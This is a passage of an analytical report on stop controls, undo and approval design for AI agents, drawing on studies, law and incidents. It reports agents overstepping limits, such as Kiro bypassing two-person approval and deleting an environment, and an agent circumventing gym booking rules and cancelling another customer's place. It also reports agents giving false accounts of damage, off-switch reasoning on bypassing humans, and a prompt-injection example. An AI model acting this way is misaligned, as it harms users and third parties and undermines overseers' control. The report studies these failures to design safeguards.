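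This is an expert forecast, not a measurement of how often a withdrawal of permission fails to reach an agent, but the mechanism is simple. Suppose the household's agent hires a second agent to negotiate with the storage provider and gives it a digital key to the account. At 17:30 the user withdraws permission, and the first agent stops. If nobody tells the second agent, it still has its instructions and a working key, and it cancels the plan at 18:00.

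The first agent could forward the withdrawal, but that works only if it kept track of every agent it had involved and each of them obeys. Cancelling the key at the storage provider is more dependable, because the provider then rejects the request whichever agent sends it. Cancellation may still take time to work, because some services accept a key until it expires without checking whether the user has cancelled it. A key that lasts an hour could then keep working for up to an hour after the user objects, however quickly the user's own agent responds.

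Agents can also acquire authority that nobody meant to give them. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. That let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, so no second person had a chance to object. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

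### Article 14 and documented stop controls

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

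The "safe state" requirement usefully rules out a button that abandons a job half-finished. But Article 14 sets no maximum stop latency and no minimum time for a person to react, so a provider could install a working button on a system that finishes its most harmful actions in nine seconds. The general duty to make oversight effective is the stronger argument against such a design. Jenkins and colleagues observe that an agent may act faster than a person could review, and argue that overseers need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Courts and regulators have not yet established how much of this is required by Article 14.

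The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An agent that manages a household's subscriptions would probably not count as high-risk, so its user would have no right to a stop button under Article 14 even after those dates.

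For now, users mostly depend on the stop controls that developers choose to provide. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that several act autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A product may have a stop control that isn't documented, but that is little help to a user who has five minutes to object and can't find it.

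## Telling the user afterwards and undoing the action

If an agent finishes before anyone can stop it, the user may still avoid lasting harm by reversing what it did. Suppose the household's agent archives an email the user wanted in the inbox and reports this immediately. The user can move the email back in a few seconds and is hardly worse off than if the agent had asked. When an action is fully reversible, reporting it immediately may protect users as well as asking first, and it takes less of their attention.

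Telling the user afterwards can save them a lot of time compared with asking first. Suppose an agent takes 100 reversible actions a month, five of them unwanted. Answering 100 questions at 20 seconds each takes the user about 33 minutes. Reading a list of 100 actions at three seconds a line takes five minutes, and reversing the five unwanted ones at a minute each takes another five. The agent also doesn't have to wait for answers.

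A report after an action can describe its effects, whereas a permission prompt can only predict them. A user who reads afterwards that "cargo build" changed their command-line settings has a reason to object that was missing from the prompt.

### Why designers prefer undo to confirmation

Interface designers made this argument long before AI agents existed. Ben Shneiderman included easy reversal of actions among the design rules he published in the 1980s, because people explore a system more confidently when they know they can correct a mistake. In his 2007 article *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*, the designer Aza Raskin argued that people who confirm deletions all day learn to click "yes" by habit, even when they have selected the wrong file. They often notice the mistake just after clicking, when an undo button would still let them recover the file.

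*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, similarly recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can reverse unwanted effects and don't have to catch every problem before approving an action.

Undo works well for people's own mistakes partly because they know what they have just done. Someone who deletes the wrong file is usually looking at the folder when it disappears. An agent's user, however, may be asleep, and can't reverse an action they don't know about. The undo period is in effect a veto window that opens after the action, and the action stands if the user does nothing.

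### The look-or-ask standard

The report also has to tell the user the right thing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a rule for when an agent may act, which they call the look-or-ask standard. It draws on the study of *presuppositions* in linguistics, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the description. An agent may act if every claim behind the action meets at least one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

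- *Settled*: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- *Resolved*: the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway.
- *Disclosed*: the agent told the user about the claim while the user could still undo the action.

In symbols, an action *a* is *licensed* if, for every claim *φ* in Π(*u*),

*σ* ⊆ *φ*, or *φ* ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or *φ* ∈ *D*ₐ.

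Π(*u*) is the set of claims that the instruction *u* relies on. *σ* is the set of situations that fit what the agent has observed, and *φ* is the set of situations in which a given claim is true. So *σ* ⊆ *φ* means the claim holds in every situation the agent hasn't ruled out. *Q*ₐ contains the claims the agent has asked about, *V*ₐ contains the claims the user has either decided in favour of the action or waived, and *D*ₐ contains the claims the agent has disclosed while the action could still be undone.

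Suppose a search for Sophia Silva shows reservation FR-5113 and a total of two matches. Every situation in *σ* has two matching reservations, while every situation in *φ* has one, so the claim is false. The agent can open the second reservation to see how it differs, but if both fit equally well, it has to ask which one the user means. Once the user names FR-5113, the agent may cancel it. If the agent can restore a cancelled reservation, it may instead cancel FR-5113 straight away and tell the user that a second one also matched. Cancelling and writing only "done" would break the rule, even if FR-5113 was the right one.

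Disclosure should cover both the action and the assumptions behind it. If an agent tells a household "I have cancelled your cloud-storage plan, saving $20", the household doesn't learn that the agent was relying on the files having another copy. A better message would be "I have cancelled the plan, but I couldn't find another copy of some files, and the provider will delete them on 4 January."

The standard counts a doubt as disclosed once the agent has told the user, whether or not the user reads or understands the message. The standard also helps only if the agent identifies the claim in doubt.

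### What agents did when a second record matched

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 tasks like the flight request. Each agent could search for records, open them and take one action, listed as permanent in the tool's description. The researchers varied what the search displayed and ran each version 80 times per agent. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest models available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

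| Matching records | What the search displayed | Runs in which earlier agents acted | Runs in which the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a note that others might match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier agents usually acted even when they knew a second record existed. When the search only counted that record, 23 of the 36 agents acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the search listed both records. Agents rarely acted after opening the second record, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs in which they hadn't opened it. The agents chose whether to open it, so a generally careful agent might have both opened the record and decided not to act. The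 difference between counting and listing is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the search displayed.

The newest models opened the second record every time the search included it in its count, and then never acted. But when nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as readily as if there had been only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by being careful only when a second record exists, because if everything it can read is the same in both situations, it is equally likely to act before asking its first question. The developer has to make the agent ask every time or give it a search that reveals the second record.

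The same problem appeared in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and zip code. When the search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The earlier agents mostly didn't question whose account it was, so they had no doubt to report afterwards. These errors didn't occur when the search required the customer's street and returned only an account with a matching street, as long as the customer knew the street and told the truth.

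### When agents could reverse the action

Telling the user afterwards protects them only if agents disclose their doubts when an action is reversible. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving 13 earlier agents a tool for restoring the record, which was described as usable at any time. When the search counted a second match, 12 of the 13 acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool also made agents that had held back from the permanent action more willing to take the reversible one.

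This condition did not include the newest models. Their restraint before permanent actions is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they would tell the user about a doubt after taking a reversible one.

The agents' instructions described only their role, so a developer might improve disclosure by asking for it. In the permanent version, Zhao and colleagues added an instruction not to choose between matching records for the user, which cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on a counted match from 54% to 9%. But with that instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of clear requests.

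Some agents disclosed a doubt only after taking a permanent action. Qwen3.5-27B took the action in about half of the runs in which the search counted a second match. In 63% of the runs where it acted, its final message mentioned the other match. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent takes an irreversible action before asking.

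### How undo works in practice

Developers use "undo" for several methods that protect the household in different ways.

| Method | What happens with the cloud-storage plan | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent fills in the cancellation form and leaves it for the user to submit. | The user submits it without reading it. |
| Delayed sending | The software holds the agent's cancellation email for ten minutes. | The user is busy for an hour. |
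| Snapshot | The software copies the files before the agent acts. | The agent can delete the copy too. |
| Grace period | The provider keeps the deleted files for 30 days. | The household looks for them on day 31. |
| Compensating action | The agent opens a new plan and uploads the files from another computer. | No other computer has them. |

Drafts and delayed sending let the user stop an action before it happens, rather than undo it afterwards. Gmail's "undo send", for example, waits up to 30 seconds before sending an email, which gives the user a short veto window. That suits someone who has just clicked "send", but not someone whose agent clicked it for them.

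*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a further, compensating action, such as a refund, can produce an acceptable result. Computer scientists developed this idea for databases in 1987, in a pattern called the saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that adapt it. SagaLLM prepares a compensating step for each part of a job in advance and runs these steps in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of completed actions.

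To choose between asking first and reporting afterwards, the software must know beforehand which actions it can reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale, using rules that consider a tool's inputs as well as its name. Of the 481 draft ratings they could compare with the tools' own labels, 118 differed. Their ratings are also open to dispute, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched theirs. Still, with this much disagreement, a tool's label is a weak reason to let an agent act without asking.

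Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depends on what has changed since the action. If a user edits a document after the agent does, restoring the version from before the agent's change could also erase the user's edits.

### Whether agents can repair their mistakes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user commits them. It takes a snapshot after each command and lists what the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but it can't commit its own changes.

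YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the original source folder. Those changes still awaited the user's decision, so the real files were intact.

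On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often. This supports the claim that undo saves attention, but the count leaves out the user's final review. A program also stood in for the user, so we can't know from this experiment whether people would have rejected the three harmful changes. The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made damage easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

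YoloFS is safer than a report afterwards because users keep their original files even if they never review the changes. Most services outside the user's computer don't hold changes back for review, so the agent has to repair its mistakes with whatever tools it has. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works covered rollback and none measured how well recovery worked. Researchers have since measured recovery in several settings, with mostly poor results.

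*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated tasks and had 12 models take over immediately after them. To recover completely, a model had to correct the mistake, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it generally also had to tell the user about the mistake. The best model recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with repair instructions.

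Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the mistakes were impossible to fix, so some of these failures were unavoidable. They couldn't establish whether another 57 were fixable. When given repair instructions, GPT-6.1 sol recovered completely from 13 of 18 customer-service mistakes that had a known fix. So a capable model can often carry out a repair once someone has worked out what to do.

Users will seldom be able to give such repair instructions. In one set of tasks, these instructions raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but telling the models that an earlier action was wrong, or even which one, made almost no difference. A user who replies "undo that" to a report gives the agent only about that much information.

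An agent can also complete the task without fixing its mistake. In another set of tasks, the original mistake remained in 40 of the 84 runs that succeeded, and in some of them the user had still paid twice.

Attempts to recover can also make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied cases in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's next attempt did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of these attempts repeated something the agent had already done. The others deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product.

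Repetition is especially likely when the agent doesn't know whether its first attempt worked. If a $1,200 subscription payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such losses with two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of normal runs, but when a confirmation went missing they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. They recovered every time on two payment tasks where the service could recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Current models are far more capable, but they too would struggle to report accurately without knowing whether the payment went through.

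When several repairs are possible, the user may not want the one the agent would choose. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans. People generally preferred fast, targeted repairs to thorough ones, but when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that has made a serious mistake should therefore let the user choose the repair, unless delay would increase the damage.

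### The gym waiting list

Sometimes the agent reports promptly and the user objects, but nobody can reverse the action. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian man called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the assistant, which ran on OpenClaw, got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent replied that it had "tested this" by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to put the person back, and the agent said it couldn't.

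The booking system reportedly didn't check whether someone cancelling a place was allowed to, so the agent could remove another customer but had no way to add them again. It might have discovered this if it had looked for a way to restore a place before cancelling one. Its "test" was a real cancellation, and by the time Andrew heard about it, objecting could not undo it.

Andrew at least had the chance to object. An agent reports to its user, though, and the customer who lost the booking was someone else. Even if the agent had restored the booking, that customer might have returned to the end of the queue.

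Information Age reports that some people doubt the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, nevertheless issued a notice about the ABC report the next day. ASD (2026) recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may involve other users or outside services. This is sensible advice even if Andrew's account is inaccurate, because a user can't accept a mistake on behalf of the other people it affects.

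Similarly, an agent can send a correction to a message, but the recipient may already have read the original and acted on it. If an agent leaks a password, the user can change it, but can't undo whatever someone has already done with it.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too, as the agent at PocketOS did. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, which programmers use to return to earlier versions of their code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. A backup is safer if the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

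### Undo periods that expire unnoticed

An undo period protects only people who notice the problem before it ends. Under the break-even rule for silence, an agent could cancel the cloud-storage plan if the household could recover its files during a grace period with $10 worth of effort. That assumed the household would notice in time. If *p* is the chance that it does, an unwanted cancellation costs $10 with probability *p* and $1,000 otherwise. With a 5% chance that the cancellation is unwanted and an expected benefit of $19, the agent should proceed only if

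0.05 × [10*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)] < 19.

This requires *p* to be above about 63%.

Suppose the grace period is 30 days and the household opens its stored files at random times, once every 90 days on average. The chance that it looks for them during the grace period is 1 − *e*^(−30/90), or 28%. To catch the mistake in time often enough, the household would also have to read and understand the agent's report about 48% of the time. That is a lot to expect of one message among hundreds, especially if it mentions only the $20 saving. A reminder shortly before the provider deletes the files would give the household another chance to save them.

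The agent may also send no report because it doesn't realise anything is wrong. In the public reports of file damage and leaks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In another 11%, it gave a false account. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unaware users is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

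### Legal rights to a later correction

Some laws let people correct a mistake after an automated system has acted. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's *electronic agent*, such as an online shop's ordering system. If the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, they can escape its effect. To do so, they must promptly notify the other party on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it.

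For example, a customer who orders ten years of storage when they meant one has this remedy if the website accepted the order immediately, but not if it first displayed the order and let them change it. Under the law, a chance to correct the order beforehand therefore replaces the right to undo it later. This gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, although evidence on permission prompts suggests many customers will click through it.

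The rule is a poor fit for a household's own AI agent. If the agent cancels the wrong plan, the storage provider could argue that no individual made an error on its website. The Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents form with each other, even if no person reviewed the agents' actions. A court would have to decide whether the agent's mistake counted as the household's, or whether the household had to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

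Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

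These rights can lead to a reversal but don't guarantee one, and Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision while someone reconsiders it. A household also can't use Article 22 against an agent it runs for its own affairs, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities. Even in Europe, Article 22 probably wouldn't have helped the customer who lost the place on the waiting list, since missing an exercise class is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

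## Designing a veto and measuring what it adds

A user can stop an announced action only if all five conditions for oversight hold. If *s* is the chance that the user stops an announced unwanted action, then

*s* = *t* × *n* × *u* × *r* × *e*.

Each factor is the chance that one condition holds, given that all earlier conditions held. The table applies invented values to 100 unwanted actions.

| Factor | What has to happen | Assumed chance | Actions the user can still stop |
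|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | The announcement arrives early enough | 0.95 | 95 |
| *n* | The user notices it | 0.5 | 48 |
| *u* | The user understands what the action will do | 0.7 | 33 |
| *r* | The user is free to refuse, and does | 0.9 | 30 |
| *e* | The refusal takes effect | 0.8 | 24 |

Although four of the five conditions usually hold and the other holds half the time, *s* is only about 0.24, so 76 of the 100 unwanted actions go ahead. If any factor is zero, the announcement prevents none of them.

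*s* also can't exceed its smallest factor, so improving that factor usually helps most. If users miss half of all announcements, a developer who perfects everything else will still prevent at most half of the unwanted actions.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero.

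| The robot's choice | Value if the human objects | Value if the human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the human and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The middle row also describes an announcement with no means to object, because the human gets *U* either way.

A human who always judges correctly stops the robot when *U* is negative and lets it continue otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average value of the action if every harmful case counts as zero. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is greater than both if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

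In the cloud-storage example, *U* is $20 with a 95% chance and −$1,000 with a 5% chance. Cancelling without a veto is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$31, and doing nothing is worth $0. Cancelling with a perfect veto is worth 0.95 × $20 = $19.

The veto is valuable because the human uses it to stop harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a stop unrelated to the action's value, such as a lightning strike, gives the robot no reason to wait. For example, a user who refuses half of all cancellations without reading them gets half of −$31, which is worse than the result of the agent proposing none.

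The human in the game always answers, so the model needs no silence rule. If the household's agent announces the cancellation and proceeds unless the user stops it, the value is

19 − 50(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.24, this is about −$19. Announcing the action is $12 better than acting silently, but the household would still be better off if the agent did nothing. Announcing and proceeding breaks even only when *s* reaches 0.62, the same threshold as in the calculation about silence.

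A veto also has costs. If *f* is the share of wanted actions that the user wrongly stops and *k* is the cost of the user's attention, the value becomes

19(1 − *f*) − 50(1 − *s*) − *k*.

Suppose the user wrongly stops one wanted cancellation in ten and spends ten minutes checking the files, which costs 75 cents at McDonald and Cranor's value for time at home. The break-even value of *s* then rises to 0.67. Most of the increase comes from the wrongly stopped cancellations.

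### Why the agent should not choose its own veto

People make mistakes, so a robot that is confident enough has a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

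Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how quickly that chance rises with the action's value. *C* is the event that the human overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot therefore gains more from waiting when it is uncertain and the human's answers depend closely on the action's value, and less when it has a strong view and the human often overrides it.

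*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, in several models of imperfect human judgement, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

This is a problem if the agent is overconfident. Suppose the household's agent puts the chance of losing the files at 0.1% when it is really 5%. It values cancelling without asking at about $19 and a perfect veto at about $20, so asking seems to gain only $1. If the user mistakenly refuses one in ten wanted cancellations, asking also seems to lose $2, so the agent goes ahead. At the correct 5%, asking this user is worth about $17 and going ahead is worth −$31.

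Making the agent doubt everything is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Even a perfectly rational user may lack information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but only the agent knows which version the deletion code suits. The best policy can be for the agent to sometimes act without waiting for the person's answer, because the person would answer without the agent's information.

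The household has the same problem if only the agent has read the provider's deletion terms and only the user knows what is on the old laptop. If the agent just asks "Cancel the plan?", the user still doesn't know the terms. The agent should include them in its question.

These models also assume the agent is trying to benefit the user. An agent that has misread its authority, or whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks, may not behave like the robot in the game. The surrounding software should therefore decide how much of a veto the user gets. The agent might be allowed to request more oversight for an action, but not less.

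### Four levels of protection

The software can base this decision on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the user could reverse it.

| | Act and report | Veto window | Approval gate | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When to use it** | The user can undo the action and is likely to notice a mistake in time | A mistake would do modest harm, and waiting would lose something | A mistake would do serious or permanent harm, or affect other people | The user never wants the agent to do this |
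| **Example** | Archiving an email | Cancelling a gym membership that costs $30 to restart | Cancelling the cloud storage | Deleting the household's backups |
| **Notice** | What changed, what the agent assumed and when undo expires | What will happen, when, and how to stop it | The exact request and its effects, including those of earlier steps | A report that the software blocked an attempt |
| **Silence rule** | The action stands | The action proceeds, if the user agreed to this rule beforehand | The action waits | The action never runs |
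| **Refusal options** | Undo it, or undo it and prevent repeats | Stop it, postpone it, or stop all similar actions | Refuse, edit, or refuse with instructions | The user can lift the ban in settings the agent cannot change |
| **Enforcement** | A snapshot or grace period that the agent cannot shorten | Software holds the tool call until the window closes | Software releases only the request the user approved | The agent has no key or permission for the action |

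Under **act and report**, the agent should meet the look-or-ask standard by reporting any doubtful assumption while the user can still undo the action.

A **veto window** often adds less than it seems to. If an agent plans to cancel a gym membership, the household might save $20 if the cancellation is wanted and lose $30 if it isn't, with a 5% chance that it isn't. If the user stops 24% of unwanted cancellations (*s* = 0.24), the window prevents an average loss of 36 cents, and reading the notice takes about 2.5 cents' worth of time. If the user also wrongly stops more than about 2% of wanted cancellations, the household would do better with a report afterwards. A window is more useful when mistakes are more common or more harmful, as long as proceeding after silence still benefits the household on average.

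*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes agents that act immediately, wait a fixed time, wait for a time the system calculates, or wait until another party acknowledges the action. If the user is asleep, a calculated veto window could run overnight, whereas a fixed ten-minute window would close before they woke. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. The undo period matters more if the user is away from the screen.

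An **approval gate** protects users who miss the message, because the cancellation waits until they approve it. With the values assumed earlier, users see the request in time in 47.5% of cases. If those who see it approve whenever they misunderstand it or do not feel free to refuse, the gate stops 76% of unwanted cancellations, compared with 24% under the veto window.

But the gate also holds back every wanted cancellation when nobody answers the notice, and its value is still about −$3. Enforcing every refusal raises that value to about 24 cents. If the notice is also clear enough for 90% of users to understand, the value rises to about $4.50. A gate therefore still needs a clear explanation and reliable enforcement.

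The software should also check that the action it runs is the one the user approved. If the agent changes the recipient or the file after approval, the software should ask again. It can also account for commands on the user's own computer whose effects become clear only after they run. For example, the test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a command that the reviewer blocks and returns the reason to the agent.

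**Prohibition** does not depend on the user's attention. Anthropic uses it in Claude Code's auto mode to stop the agent from sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. The automated reviewer never approves this, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A prohibition is weaker if a model has to recognise the forbidden action. Yan built a program in which a model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the harmless ones. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, it missed 11% but interfered with 7% of the harmless tools. Withholding the key an action requires is more reliable, where possible.

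### Spending the user's attention

Requiring approval for every action would be safest if users reviewed the thousandth request as carefully as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions that a model had scored for risk.

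When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests and the system referred every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When the system referred only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Under a policy that referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success.

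Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulation is still useful because it shows that each request uses attention the user may need for a later one. Developers should therefore count requests across all of an agent's tools, since a sensible number for each tool can add up to too many for one person.

The timing of requests matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and found that they typically confirmed the work, looked for the source of any error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time for all four steps.

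In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The model assumes that the agent can redo faulty work, so it is a good guide to checking a draft or a spreadsheet. It should not be used to decide whether to ask before a permanent deletion, where saving time is a minor concern.

### Showing the combined consequence

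A request can look harmless because the danger comes from an earlier step. Suppose an agent moves a household's photos from a full laptop to the cloud on Monday, and on Friday it asks to cancel the cloud plan. The household might reasonably approve each action separately, but together they destroy the only copy of the photos.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for this problem, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt would show nothing wrong.

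The ledger's screen shows a quote of the user's original restriction and the exact action awaiting approval. It then shows the combined effect in plain words, in this case that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded steps that support this statement. It does not include a judgment on whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The last column below applies each screen's approval rates to the cloud-storage example, assuming the user answers every request.

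| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value in the cloud-storage example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | −$10.10 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | −$4.60 |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | $0.40 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | $4.20 |

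For the ledger, the value is 0.858 × $19 − 0.242 × $50, or about $4.20. These figures only illustrate how much the approval rates matter, because people might judge a cloud-storage request differently.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the effect of organising it is less certain. The log and the ledger contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

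Half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than a household would see, so real users would probably be less alert. The participants were also enforcing restrictions that the researchers had written, rather than protecting their own files.

The 20 people who used the ledger saw correct statements about consequences. In a real product, an automatic monitor has to produce these statements. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without human reviewers. It records the agent's tool calls and ignores what the agent says about them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor labels the file with the origins of everything used to make it. The monitor then compares the agent's next action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

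The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Hossain and colleagues then let the monitor block violations and unknown cases for two small open models. With blocking, one model carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

This reduction of about 40 percentage points is much larger than the ledger's uncertain effect on people, and it required no human decision. It does not show that the screen improves judgement, and the human study does not show how people would respond if the monitor missed something or gave a false account.

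The monitor also relied on a complete record of events and on the user's own restriction. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but only 51 when part of it was missing. Without the restriction, it detected only 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15. Such a monitor therefore has little to enforce when a household has never mentioned its photos.

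### Whether an automated reviewer makes the veto unnecessary

An automated reviewer can catch far more dangerous actions than a tired user, as one did in a comparison with Anthropic's 1,053 testers. This is a strong argument against relying on a user's veto for actions that almost nobody wants, such as publishing a password, because people have little to add and asking them uses up their attention.

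Many unwanted actions are ordinary, though, and whether they are unwanted depends on the user. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy, and the other 22 refused it. The same split occurred over letting the assistant read private messages. A reviewer that applies one rule to everyone would make the wrong decision for at least a third of these people.

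Reviewers also disagree about risk in general. When Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes, the pragmatic one rated 87 of 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

A reviewer can do much better if the user has stated what they want. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether reviewing models judge the same operation differently when the user's authorisation changes. Qwen3.5-27B judged both versions correctly in 23 of 24 pairs, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in four. A household that writes "never delete the only copy of a file" could therefore get useful protection from a capable reviewer, if the reviewer also knows where the copies are.

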